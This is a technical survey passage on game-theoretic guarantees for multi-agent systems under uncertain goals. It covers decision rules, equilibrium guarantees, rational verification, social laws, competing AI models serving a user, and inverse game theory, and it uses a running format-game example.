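Lorini notes that researchers have found axioms for both the worst-case and the best-case rule. These axioms show what an agent commits itself to by following a rule, but not which rule it should follow. The right choice seems to depend on the agent's purpose.

An agent whose owner can't survive a bad result has a good reason to plan for the worst case. Minimising regret suits an agent whose owner will look back and ask how much better it could have done. Hyafil and Boutilier think it the most natural rule for agents without probabilities, though they don't argue for this at length. Awkwardly, under this rule, adding an option that the agent doesn't want can reverse its preference between the others. Suppose a MATCH agent 1 gains a third format, Z, which pays 3 if its partner chooses Y and −10 if its partner chooses X, and the partners behave as in the least-regret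 solution. The agent never uses Z, because the possible loss is too large. But it could now have had 3 against DIFFER, so its regret there is at least 2. Its best strategy is now to choose Y every time, when before it chose X two-thirds of the time. The worst-case rule and Hurwicz's rule don't have this problem, since they score each strategy without reference to the alternatives.

Optimism is the hardest to defend as a general policy. Like a cautious agent, an optimist may base its choice on one very unlikely type of partner. If agent 2 were DIFFER 999 times out of 1,000 and PREFER-X otherwise, an optimistic MATCH agent 1 would still choose X every time and would average a payoff of 0.002. The two better arguments for optimism both depend on further facts. One is that the favourable cases are likely enough, which requires at least a rough estimate of their probability. The other is that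 a reputation for optimism changes what others do, as with the two firms.

### Agents that follow different rules

In the large format game, agent 2's rule affects its choice only if agent 1 is cautious. If agent 1 is an optimist, it always chooses X, so agent 2 faces no uncertainty. If agent 1 minimises regret, it chooses X at least two-thirds of the time whatever its goal, and agent 2's best choice is then the same under all three rules.

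Now suppose that agent 1 plans for the worst case and agent 2 is an optimist, and that both know this. An optimistic DIFFER agent hopes to meet a PREFER-X agent, so it always chooses Y. A MATCH agent 1 responds by choosing X with probability 1/3, which gives it 2/3 whoever its partner is. Both the MATCH agent and the DIFFER agent do worse than if agent 2 were cautious too. In that case, the MATCH agent could get 1 against the other types and still get 2/3 against DIFFER, and the DIFFER agent would get 1/2 against a MATCH agent instead of 1/3.

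Agents that don't know each other's rules can treat the rule as another unknown. Each candidate is then a goal paired with a rule, such as a cautious MATCH agent or a regret-minimising one. An equilibrium exists if every candidate either plans for the worst case or minimises regret, because in both cases an agent's best strategies form a convex set. Existence is no longer guaranteed if some candidates plan for the best case.

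## Guarantees about outcomes when both goals and equilibria are uncertain

A designer often cares more about a property of the outcome than about the exact profile that produces it. For example, a network operator may need two agents to use the same format but not mind whether it is X or Y. To predict whether such a property will hold, the designer has to account for uncertainty about both goals and equilibria, since there may be several candidate goal assignments and several equilibria under each.

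### Four kinds of guarantee

Either unknown can come with "every" or with "some", which gives four possible claims about a property. This table tests the property "both agents choose X" on the pure equilibria of the format game:

| Goal assignments | Equilibria | Small set | Large set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every | Every | False | False |
| Every | Some | True | False |
| Some | Every | True | True |
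| Some | Some | True | True |

In the small set, (X, X) is an equilibrium under all four assignments, so every assignment has at least one equilibrium with the property. Not every equilibrium has it, because two MATCH agents can also settle on (Y, Y). In the large set, at least one assignment has no equilibrium with the property, because the only equilibrium between a PREFER-X agent and a DIFFER agent is (X, Y).

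A designer who can't influence the agents needs "every, every", and must also assume that they reach an equilibrium. "Every, some" is useful to a designer who can steer the agents, for instance by recommending a format. In the small set, recommending X works for all the assignments, but in general the right recommendation may depend on the goals. "Some, every" helps only if the agents turn out to have favourable goals, and "some, some" means that the designer can't rule the property out.

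Ruling out a harmful outcome requires disproving the "some, some" claim that it occurs in some equilibrium under some assignment. In the small set, this claim is false for the outcome "the formats differ", so the formats agree in every pure equilibrium under every assignment. The network operator therefore has the guarantee it needs, although it doesn't know which format the agents will use.

This guarantee holds only for pure equilibria. In the mixed equilibrium between two MATCH agents, the formats agree with probability 5/9. Counting more equilibria makes it harder for a claim to hold in every equilibrium and easier for it to hold in some equilibrium. Adding candidate assignments has the same effect on claims about every or some assignment.

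A property can have the strongest guarantee even when no necessary equilibrium exists. For example, agent 1 may be PREFER-X while agent 2 is either PREFER-X or DIFFER. No profile is an equilibrium in both of the resulting games, but agent 1 chooses X in every equilibrium of each game.

All four claims assume that the agents know each other's goals. Agents without this knowledge may play a profile that is not a Nash equilibrium of the real game, as happens in the least-regret solution of the large game when both agents are MATCH. The designer would have to test the property on such agents' equilibrium rules instead.

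### Guarantees that hold because there is no equilibrium

A claim can hold in every equilibrium without holding in any, because there may be no equilibria. Suppose agent 1 is MATCH, and agent 2 is either PREFER-X or DIFFER. If agent 2 is PREFER-X, the only equilibrium is (X, X). If agent 2 is DIFFER, there is no pure equilibrium, so any claim about all pure equilibria is true. "Both agents choose X" therefore holds in every pure equilibrium under every assignment.

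This guarantee is useless if agent 2 is DIFFER. If the agents took turns switching to their best response, they would cycle through (X, X), (X, Y), (Y, Y) and (Y, X), and both would choose X only a quarter of the time. In the mixed equilibrium, both choose X with probability 1/6.

The simplest remedy is to also require that an equilibrium exist under every assignment. Another is to include mixed equilibria, which every finite game has. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) proposes a third for long games in which suitable equilibria may not exist. It requires the property to hold whenever agents behave as rationally as possible, meaning that the amount an agent could gain by deviating is as small as the game allows.

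In every pure profile, at least one of the two agents, MATCH or DIFFER, can gain 1 or more by deviating. The largest gain is exactly 1 in (X, X), (X, Y) and (Y, Y), so no pure profile is closer to equilibrium than these three. Both agents choose X only in (X, X), so the guarantee fails, as it should.

The problem is worse if the designer also chooses part of the system, because a design that leaves the other agents without any equilibrium automatically passes a test that applies to every equilibrium. Brice calls this the temptation of chaos.

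### Actions that agents might play in equilibrium

A designer may want to know whether an agent will ever use a particular action, such as a risky one. Brill and colleagues call an action essential if an agent plays it with positive probability in at least one Nash equilibrium, including mixed ones. In a game with some unspecified payoffs, a *possible equilibrium action* is essential for at least one way of filling them in ("some, some"), and a *necessary equilibrium action* is essential for all of them ("every, some"). To rule out a risky action in equilibrium, the designer therefore has to show that it is not a possible equilibrium action.

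In their two-by-two example, the row player receives the payoffs below and the column player receives the negative of each:

| Row player's payoffs | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | −2 | 1 |
| Bottom | −1 or 1 | 0 |

The designer sets the unspecified payoff and wants the row player to avoid Top. If the designer sets this payoff to 1 to make Bottom attractive, the row player still chooses Top with probability 1/4 in equilibrium. Left becomes risky for the column player, who therefore chooses Right with probability 3/4, and Top is the row player's better reply to Right.

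If the designer chooses −1 instead, Left is better for the column player whatever the row player does. The row player's best reply to Left is Bottom, which loses 1, while Top would lose 2, so it never plays Top. The designer succeeds by making the desired action worse, which lowers the row player's expected payoff from 1/4 in the other version to −1.

The same analysis applies if nobody chooses the missing payoff and the observer doesn't know it. Top is then a possible equilibrium action but not a necessary one, while Bottom is necessary. A single unknown payoff has a larger effect in their symmetric game with actions a, b, c and d. If a beats d, players use only a and c in equilibrium, but if d beats a, some equilibrium has them using all four actions equally often.

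### Why the search is hard

In a two-player zero-sum game with known payoffs, a computer can find all the essential actions in polynomial time. Brill and colleagues prove that with unspecified payoffs, deciding whether an action is a possible equilibrium action is NP-complete, and deciding whether it is a necessary one is coNP-complete. A "no" answer to the second question can be proved briefly by filling in the payoffs so that the action is not essential, but finding such payoffs may be hard.

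The hardness proof for necessary actions builds a set-cover problem into a game. In a set-cover problem, one must choose at most k sets from a list so that together they contain every element. For example, the first three of the sets {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {3, 5} and {2, 4} together contain all the numbers from 1 to 5.

For each set, the game has two rows and one unspecified payoff. If the payoff is −1, the row player uses the row that represents choosing the set, and if it is 1, the row player uses the other row. Each element has a column that the column player has an incentive to play if no chosen set contains the element. An extra row gives the row player a very large payoff against these columns, so the row player uses it if any element is uncovered. The remaining payoffs limit the number of chosen sets to k. The row player can therefore avoid the extra row under some completion exactly when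 at most k sets cover every element. An algorithm that could always tell whether the extra row is a necessary equilibrium action would also solve set cover.

The problems remain hard even in symmetric zero-sum games in which all payoffs are −1, 0 or 1. The proof encodes a logical formula as such a game. Each unspecified payoff sets a variable to true or false, and each clause has an action that players avoid if the clause is true. One further action is essential exactly when players avoid all the clause actions, so it is a possible equilibrium action if and only if some choice of truth values satisfies the formula. Allowing the unspecified payoffs to take any value between −1 and 1 doesn't make the problem easier.

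Approximation doesn't help a designer either. Suppose the designer gets 1 if a player uses a certain action and 0 otherwise. An algorithm that guaranteed a fixed positive fraction of the best achievable result would have to find a positive result whenever one exists. It would therefore solve the NP-complete problem exactly.

These results are consistent with the easy test for necessary equilibria, which checks each agent separately. That test starts with a given profile, but here the equilibrium changes with the unknown payoffs. The difficulty also depends on the number of completions. One can solve a short list of complete zero-sum games one at a time, but twenty unspecified payoffs with three possible values each give about 3.5 billion games.

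Brill and colleagues therefore wrote the search for possible equilibrium actions as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program chooses the missing payoffs and an equilibrium together to maximise the probability of a given action. They tested it on 100 random games of each size, with payoffs of −1, 0 and 1. They left either n/2 or n payoffs unspecified in games with n actions, and stopped once the average solution time exceeded 10 seconds. Even on fairly small games, the program clearly outperformed a search through every way of filling in the missing payoffs.

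The program searches for one completion and one equilibrium, so it is designed for the "some, some" case. Minimising the action's probability instead doesn't identify necessary actions, because the program might find an equilibrium that avoids the action even though another equilibrium of the same game uses it. Minimising does work in symmetric games without ties between different actions, because the equilibrium is unique. Brill and colleagues leave games that are not zero-sum as an open problem.

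### Properties of long-running systems

Software agents usually act many times, and a designer may want to know whether some event will eventually happen or keep happening. Engineers express such properties in temporal logic, using operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". *Model checking* tests whether a property holds on some or all possible runs of a system, but many of these runs may involve choices that no sensible agent would make. *Rational verification* checks only the runs that can arise when the agents' strategies form an equilibrium. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool called EVE that tests whether a property holds in some or in every Nash equilibrium.

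EVE takes a description of the system, a goal for each agent and the property to test. Each goal is a formula that a run of the system either satisfies or doesn't. EVE translates the problem into a collection of parity games, which are two-player games on graphs for which good algorithms exist. It can also construct the equilibrium strategies and check whether any equilibrium exists. This check is useful because a guarantee about every equilibrium holds trivially when there are none.

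Suppose two agents play the format game forever without randomising. Agent 1's goal, which the designer shares, is that both agents choose X infinitely often. If agent 2 also has this goal, there is an equilibrium in which both always choose X. But repeating the game doesn't remove the bad equilibrium, in which both always choose Y, because neither agent can achieve the goal alone.

Agent 1 may not join agent 2 in choosing X, even if agent 2's goal is only to choose X infinitely often itself. In one Nash equilibrium, agent 1 always chooses Y, while agent 2 chooses X and threatens to switch to Y forever if agent 1 ever chooses X. Agent 1 gains nothing by deviating, because the two would choose X together only once.

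This threat isn't credible, because carrying it out would defeat agent 2's own goal. Brice mainly studies *subgame-perfect equilibria*, which exclude such threats by requiring the strategies to remain a Nash equilibrium after every possible history. In such an equilibrium, agent 2 must eventually choose X again after any history. Agent 1 can wait for that round, choose X too and then wait for the next one, so both choose X infinitely often. If agent 2 has the same goal as agent 1, however, always choosing Y is still a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The property is therefore guaranteed across subgame-perfect equilibria under only one of agent 2's two candidate goals.

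### The cost of checking, and what unknown goals add

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, study how hard it is to decide whether some Nash equilibrium has a given property. The difficulty depends on the language used to express the goals and properties. LTL, or linear temporal logic, is a general language for describing runs. GR(1) is the part of LTL with formulas of the form "if these things happen infinitely often, so do those". Agents may also care about their long-run average payoff.

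| Agents' goals | Property | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time for a fixed number of agents |
| Average payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

An algorithm for a 2EXPTIME-complete problem may need time that grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is impractical except for small systems. PSPACE problems can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though solving them may still take a very long time. Ordinary LTL model checking is also in PSPACE, so taking the agents' incentives into account doesn't raise the complexity class when the goals are in GR(1).

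A property holds in every equilibrium if its negation holds in none, so the results for LTL properties cover whether a property holds in every equilibrium as well as whether it holds in some equilibrium. The negation of a GR(1) property usually can't be written in GR(1), so the other two results don't automatically cover the "every equilibrium" case.

All these results assume known goals. If the goals are only known to come from a candidate set, one can repeat the check for each assignment of goals to agents. For LTL goals, this leaves the problem in the same complexity class, because an exponential number of doubly exponential computations still takes doubly exponential time. Problems in PSPACE also stay there, since the computer can reuse its memory for each assignment. In the NP-complete case, "some, some" stays in NP because a proof can name one assignment and one equilibrium. "Every,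 some" may be harder, because each assignment needs its own equilibrium. Even when the complexity class stays the same, the running time grows with the number of assignments, which can be a serious problem.

The problem may be different in kind if the agents themselves don't know each other's goals. Harsanyi's method turns unknown goals into a chance move that agents can't fully observe, so they have imperfect information. Gutierrez and colleagues report that rational verification is undecidable in general when agents have imperfect information, which means no algorithm can solve every case. Their result leaves open whether the problem is decidable in the special case where only the goals are hidden.

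Players' attitudes to risk also affect how hard it is to decide whether a game has an equilibrium in which each player's payoff lies within a given range. Brice studies this problem for games with chance moves. It is undecidable if players can randomise and want to maximise their expected payoff, but NP-complete if the players are all extremely averse to risk or extremely inclined to take it.

### Testing a social law

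A designer can restrict what agents may do instead of predicting an equilibrium. A *social law* is a set of such restrictions, like traffic rules. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) examines how much each agent can lose if every agent obeys the law but otherwise plans as if it were alone.

Each agent assumes that the others follow a fixed default, such as standing still, and finds its best plan on that assumption. Let Eᵢ be the expected payoff agent i would get if the assumption were true. In reality, the others are carrying out plans of their own. Let Fᵢ be the lowest expected payoff agent i can get when every agent follows some plan that is optimal in this sense. The robustness of the system is

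α = the minimum over all agents i of Fᵢ / Eᵢ.

If α is 0.8, every agent gets at least 80% of the payoff it planned for. The definition requires positive payoffs, and Fernandez and colleagues use an analogous measure for costs.

To compute α, one first solves a separate planning problem for each agent and records all of that agent's optimal actions in each situation. Then, for each agent i, one solves another planning problem, in which a single controller picks from all the agents' optimal actions to hurt agent i as much as possible. The solution gives Fᵢ.

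In one example, two agents start at opposite corners of a two-by-two grid and want to swap places. Each has two shortest routes. If they choose routes through the same empty corner, they collide and get nothing. Under a law that allows only clockwise moves, they take different routes and both arrive.

Fernandez and colleagues also tested longer grids. When every move succeeded, the clockwise law, together with a rule about where agents may change rows, raised the robustness of swapping corners from a low value to 1. Perfect robustness was no longer possible when moves sometimes failed. They also tested a law that made agents move slowly, which prevented slips but carried a larger penalty per step. This law helped agents moving in opposite directions in adjacent lanes. When combined with the clockwise law, it helped on short grids but hurt on long ones. A designer therefore has to compare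 laws by α × Eᵢ, the payoff an agent can count on, since a very restrictive law may raise α but lower Eᵢ by a larger factor.

In the format game, α depends on the default. If both agents in the small set assume that the other uses X, both choose X and get the 2 they planned for, whatever their goals, so α is 1. If the default is Y, a MATCH agent plans to choose Y and get 1, but it gets 0 if its partner is PREFER-X and chooses X, so α is 0. Two MATCH agents would both choose Y and get half of what they could have had with X, but α would still be 1 because robustness measures only whether plans work out.

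The worst case here covers all the agents' optimal plans but only one assignment of goals, since the method assumes that the payoffs are known. The plans also don't have to form an equilibrium, because no agent adapts to what the others actually do. One could extend the method by testing each candidate assignment separately. A quicker way would be to let the imaginary controller use any action that is optimal for some candidate goal. This would give a safe lower bound on each Fᵢ, but the bound would often be too low, because the controller could make an agent pursue one goal at one step and another at the next.

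### Competing models and the user between them

The methods so far check a particular system. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a condition on the agents' goals under which every equilibrium is good for a user. The agents are AI models or the companies that make them, and none of them needs to have the same goals as the user.

They illustrate part of the argument with a judge who gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer know the truth, and each commits in advance to a rule for what to tell the judge. These are their payoffs:

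| Verdict and truth | Prosecutor | Defence | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict the guilty | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Convict the innocent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Acquit the guilty | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Acquit the innocent | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose each lawyer ignores the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer says "innocent" whenever the defendant is innocent and half the time when the defendant is guilty. On hearing "innocent", the judge thinks guilt and innocence equally likely and, by assumption, acquits. The judge averages 5/3, which is no better than convicting everybody.

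But this is not an equilibrium, because the prosecutor averages 2/3 and could get 4/3 by revealing the truth. The lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's, so if the judge averages less than 2, the lawyers together do too. If either lawyer revealed the truth, they would together get 2, so at least one of them must gain by revealing it. The judge therefore always reaches the right verdict in equilibrium, even though both lawyers are biased, and doesn't need to know which lawyer wants what.

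In general, let u(a, y) be the user's utility when she takes action a and the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be model i's utility. All utilities lie between 0 and 1. The condition is that there are non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y.

Apart from the constant, the user's utility must then be within ε of a weighted average of the models' utilities, though nobody has to know the weights. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the models' utilities.

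Let V be the utility the user would get from one perfectly aligned model. Suppose that if any one model switched to behaving like that aligned model, the user would get at least V, and the outcome would be the same whichever model switched. In equilibrium, no model gains by switching, so the weighted average of the models' utilities is at least as high as it would be after a switch. This average differs from the user's utility by at most ε, both in equilibrium and after a switch, so the user gets at least V − 2ε in every equilibrium.

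The assumption about switching holds if an aligned model could give the user enough information to identify her best action, since it then doesn't matter which model she gets it from. The guarantee also covers at least one equilibrium in this case. If two or more models give her that information, no model can change her choice alone, so their behaviour is an equilibrium.

Collina and colleagues prove two further versions. In one, the user evaluates all the models and then uses only the one that serves her best on average. The bound V − 2ε then holds without any assumption about what she could learn from an aligned model, since any model can get her to choose it by behaving like an aligned one.

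The other version needs only approximate learning. The user honestly reports her beliefs in each round of conversation and is more likely to choose better actions, but doesn't always choose the best one. The two sides' information must also overlap in a certain way. This guarantee is very weak for conversations of realistic length. Even with two actions and ε = 0, the bound requires more than 10²² rounds to limit the user's loss to 0.3. Real conversations may do far better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

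### When the user's goals lie between the models'

In one example, each drug company offers a medical model that gives good advice but is biased towards the company's own drug. If every treatment uses exactly one company's drug, these biases add up to a constant, so the average of the models matches the doctor's goal. However, no weighted average would remove a bias that all the models share, such as a bias towards prescribing a drug rather than none.

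Collina and colleagues also show that the condition is likely to hold if developers all aim at the user's utility and make independent errors that average to zero, but this can require many models. With ten actions and ten states, their formula requires 415 models to reach ε = 0.1 with 95% probability, and the user could still lose 0.2. Fewer models would be needed if one could choose the weights well, but more if the models had similar errors, as they may if developers use similar data and methods.

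In a test of the condition, GPT-4.1 mini judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. Its answers to one prompt stood in for the user, and its answers to 100 rewordings of that prompt stood in for the models. The best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single model. In a similar test with films, where the average ratings of real viewers stood in for the user, the reduction was 71% if the weights had to add up to 1 and 75% otherwise. Weighting all the models equally worked poorly, and for films it was worse than using the best single model.

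They also compared survey answers from real people with those of nine language models. Combinations of models again matched individual respondents' answers more closely than the best single model did.

These tests support the claim that a combination can be closer to a person's views than any of its parts. But they measure average error, while the stated condition limits the error for every action and state. A combination could have a small average error and still be badly wrong about the few choices that matter most. The theorem can be weakened to depend only on outcomes that arise in equilibrium or with an aligned model, but one has to know which outcomes those are.

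Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small games in which the user picks one of up to five or six models. Her utility in the worst equilibrium was never below the bound and was usually above it. Adding a second model often brought a large improvement.

The guarantee requires the models or their makers to reach an equilibrium of a very complicated game. The convex-hull condition alone is not enough. In the example of the two lawyers, the judge gained nothing from them when each ignored the other. The user must also know how each model behaves and correctly interpret what it tells her. Finally, the models must commit to their behaviour in advance. Collina and colleagues think this fits current models, whose weights are fixed before release, but may not fit agents that remember past conversations and adapt to the user.

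## When a set of candidate goals is narrow enough to be informative

A guarantee that covers every candidate goal depends on which goals are candidates. The format game allows three. Suppose instead that an observer knows the available actions but nothing about what the agents want, so every utility function is a candidate. Then, if each agent has at least two actions, every profile is a possible equilibrium and none is a necessary one.

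If every agent's payoff is always 0, no agent can gain by switching, so every profile is an equilibrium and therefore possible. No profile is necessary, because each agent has at least two actions and so, in any profile, plays some action a with probability below 1. If an agent's payoff is 1 when it plays a and 0 otherwise, it would gain by always playing a, so the profile is not an equilibrium under this goal.

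*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) describes constant payoffs as one of many spurious solutions that appear when the payoff functions are unrestricted. Researchers commonly respond by assuming that each payoff function has a known form with a few unknown parameters.

Excluding indifferent agents does not help. For any pure profile s, there is a goal that assigns utility 1 to s and 0 to every other profile. If all the agents have this goal, each of them loses by leaving s. The profile (Y, X), for example, is impossible in both the small and the large candidate set, but it is an equilibrium between two agents that want that combination of formats. Requiring agents to rank all profiles without ties does not help either, because some ranking still puts s at the top. Any mixed profile is an equilibrium among agents that care only about what the others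 do. These agents are not indifferent between outcomes, but every strategy is a best response for them.

An informative set therefore has to exclude goals that an agent could definitely have. Both sets in the format game do this, since neither includes DIFFER as a possibility for agent 1.

### How wrong a best guess can be

An observer may have a reasonable guess about the payoffs and some idea of how far off it could be. Let r be this reference assignment, and let s be a pure profile in which each agent's action beats its alternatives by a margin of at least m. That is, rᵢ(s) ≥ rᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) + m for every agent i and every alternative a. Suppose that every candidate utility is within ε of the reference at every profile. Then

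uᵢ(s) ≥ rᵢ(s) − ε ≥ rᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) + m − ε ≥ uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) + m − 2ε.

If m ≥ 2ε, no agent gains by switching under any candidate, so s is a necessary equilibrium. The factor of 2 is needed because the reference may both overstate the payoff from staying and understate the payoff from switching.

With two MATCH agents as the reference, each agent gets 2 at (X, X) and would get 0 by switching, so the margin is 2 and the profile is necessary if ε is at most 1. The PREFER-X table differs from the MATCH table by at most 1, so the condition covers the small set, which agrees with the earlier finding that (X, X) is necessary there. The condition doesn't cover the large set, because the DIFFER table differs from the MATCH table by 2 when both agents choose X. At (Y, Y) the margin is 1, so the condition requires ε to be at most 1/2.

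If the candidate set contains every utility function within ε of the reference, the condition is exact. When m is the smallest margin and is below 2ε, one of the candidates lowers some agent's payoff at s by ε, raises its payoff from the best alternative by ε, and so makes switching worthwhile. The status of each pure profile then depends on ε as follows:

| Error ε around two MATCH agents | (X, X) | (Y, Y) | (X, Y) and (Y, X) |
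|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/2 | necessary | necessary | impossible |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | necessary | possible | impossible |
| Above 1 | possible | possible | possible |

The last column follows from the same reasoning in reverse. At (X, Y), agent 2 would gain 2 by switching to X in the reference game, so it would gain at least 2 − 2ε under every candidate. For these two agents, a set of this kind is therefore enough to determine whether each pure profile is an equilibrium when ε is at most 1/2, but not enough to determine this for any of them when ε is above 1.

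For other sets, the condition is stricter than necessary in two ways. First, it requires closeness at every profile, although only s and the profiles that one agent can reach from s matter. MATCH and PREFER-X agree exactly at those profiles when s is (X, X). Second, it depends on the scale of the payoffs. An agent whose payoffs are ten times those in the MATCH table has the same best responses as a MATCH agent, but its payoffs differ from the reference by up to 18, so it makes sense to put all the candidates on a common scale before measuring ε.

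### Approximate equilibria

When m = 0, the chain of inequalities shows that any equilibrium of the reference game is a 2ε-approximate equilibrium for every candidate, meaning that no agent can gain more than 2ε by deviating from it. The result includes mixed equilibria, because expected payoffs are averages and so also differ by at most ε.

Mixed equilibria need this weaker guarantee because they have no margin. In the mixed equilibrium between two MATCH agents, each is indifferent between X and Y. If the payoff of 2 is really 2.1, both agents do better with X, so the mixed strategies are no longer an equilibrium. But switching to X gains each agent only about 0.02, well under the 0.2 that the guarantee allows.

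*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) studies games whose payoffs can only be estimated from a noisy simulator, where small errors can create or destroy exact equilibria. It proves that if all the estimates are within ε of the true payoffs, every equilibrium of the real game is a 2ε-equilibrium of the estimated game, and every 2ε-equilibrium of the estimated game is a 4ε-equilibrium of the real one. An observer who lists all the 2ε-equilibria of a reference game therefore includes every equilibrium of any game whose payoffs are within ε of it. The paper's method also saves simulation time by no longer sampling payoffs once they are estimated well enough.

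The guarantee is not very informative if 2ε is large compared with the payoffs. At ε = 1, it allows an agent in the format game to gain 2 by switching, which is the most a MATCH agent can get.

### What an observed equilibrium reveals

One way to narrow the set is to watch the agents. *Inverse game theory* is the study of which utility functions could have produced the observed behaviour, usually assuming that the behaviour is an equilibrium.

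If both agents in the format game always choose X, this assumption rules out DIFFER for agent 2 but, as before, doesn't distinguish MATCH from PREFER-X. Indifference also remains possible if the observer includes it among the candidate goals.

Mixed behaviour reveals more because an agent that randomises must be indifferent between its actions. Suppose that both agents choose X a third of the time. Two MATCH agents would do this in their mixed equilibrium, but so would two agents that want to choose different formats and get 2 from choosing Y against X and 1 from choosing X against Y. An observer can infer from the frequencies that an agent's choice matters twice as much against X as against Y, but not whether the agents want to agree or to differ.

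An observer can resolve such ambiguities with a further assumption, such as a general principle for choosing payoffs, or can keep all the payoffs that fit. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. Its *feasible payoff set* contains all payoff tables under which the observed strategies form an equilibrium. This candidate set comes from behaviour instead of prior knowledge.

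In this model, two players have n actions each, and each player uses the same mixed strategy in every round. The learner sees only the actions and has to estimate the strategies from how often each action is played. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated set of payoff tables should be within a distance h of the true set, meaning that every table in either set has a table in the other that differs from it by at most h in any entry.

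If the players are in an exact equilibrium, no fixed number of observed rounds is enough in general to identify the set of payoffs consistent with their behavior. Suppose agent 2 always chooses X. If agent 1 always chooses X too, then X must be at least as good for it as Y. If agent 1 instead chooses Y once in a million rounds, X and Y must be exactly equally good for it, which excludes MATCH. The two cases allow very different sets of payoffs, but a learner can hardly tell them apart after watching a thousand rounds. Still rarer actions would take even more rounds to detect.

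Barbara and colleagues therefore assume that players use each action either never or with a probability of at least π. The number of rounds needed is then of the order of

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / h²,

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the time it takes to find out which actions the players use. For an action with a probability of 1%, it takes about 300 rounds to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The second term is the time it takes to estimate the probabilities, and it quadruples when h is halved.

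The problem also becomes solvable if the players are only in an approximate equilibrium, in which neither could gain more than α by switching. A MATCH agent that mistakenly chooses Y against X once in a million rounds loses only 0.000002 per round on average, so a small tolerance keeps MATCH in the set. The number of rounds needed is now of the order of

(n + log(1/δ)) / (h²α)

when h is small. Making α ten times smaller requires ten times as many rounds, and the number grows without limit as α approaches 0. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can do better than these rates in the worst case. A very simple method achieves them, which is to compute the observed frequencies and return all payoffs that would make those frequencies an equilibrium, or an α-equilibrium. If the players are in fact in an exact equilibrium with very rare actions, a learner can still estimate the α-equilibrium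 set, which contains their true payoffs.

Observing more rounds makes the estimate of the set more accurate, but it doesn't make the set small. Constant payoffs belong to the set however long the observer watches. The observed profile is an equilibrium under every member by construction, so the observer can't use the set to test whether the agents are in equilibrium. The set can still restrict the payoffs that matter for other profiles. To narrow it much further, the observer needs to see the agents in different situations or know more about how they make mistakes.

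### Learning from mistakes

A perfectly rational agent never takes an action that is always worse than another, so its behaviour doesn't show how much worse the action is. The behaviour of an agent that makes mistakes does show this if mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. In the *logit* model, an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(λ × the action's expected payoff). At λ = 0 it chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows it comes closer to always choosing a best response.

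Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, apply the model to games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. If agent 1 leads in the format game and λ = 1, agent 2 chooses X with these probabilities:

| Agent 2's goal | When agent 1 chooses X | When agent 1 chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| MATCH | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| PREFER-X | 0.88 | 0.73 |
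| DIFFER | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The payoff advantage of X over Y is the logarithm of the ratio of X's probability to Y's. For a MATCH agent, this advantage is 2 in the first column and −1 in the second. If the agent had responded perfectly rationally, its choices would have shown only the signs of these advantages.

Wu and colleagues prove that, if the leader can observe the exact probability of each follower action, it needs to try only as many strategies as it has actions, however many actions the follower has. These observations determine the follower's payoffs except for amounts that depend only on the leader's action, which don't affect the follower's behaviour. Estimating the probabilities from individual responses takes more rounds, but the number grows only moderately with the size of the game. Earlier methods for perfectly rational followers could need exponentially many rounds.

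These results take λ as known. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) considers the case where it isn't. Doubling all the payoffs and halving λ leaves every probability the same, so a careful agent with little at stake looks just like an erratic agent with a lot at stake. For two-player zero-sum games, the paper fixes the overall size of the payoffs by assumption, then estimates both the payoffs and the agents' degree of rationality. Even if the assumed size is wrong, the estimated payoffs have the right proportions. In the paper's tests, the error in these proportions stayed small when the assumed size was wrong by up to a factor of ten. Assuming the wrong size affects ε and m, but not which profiles are exact equilibria, because multiplying an agent's payoffs by a positive number never changes its best responses.

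### Noisy records and the wrong model of behaviour

Even if agents play well, records of their play may contain errors. Suppose that in ten rounds agent 1 always chooses X, while agent 2 chooses X nine times and Y once. If the observer requires every round to be an equilibrium, the round with Y rules out MATCH and PREFER-X for agent 2, and the other nine rule out DIFFER, so no candidate is left.

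*Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) instead scores each candidate by how much the agents could have gained by switching, averaged over the observations. Agent 2 adds 0.2 per round to this score under MATCH or PREFER-X and 0.9 under DIFFER, so the first two fit much better. The payoffs need a common scale too, because a candidate with very small payoffs always gets a low score.

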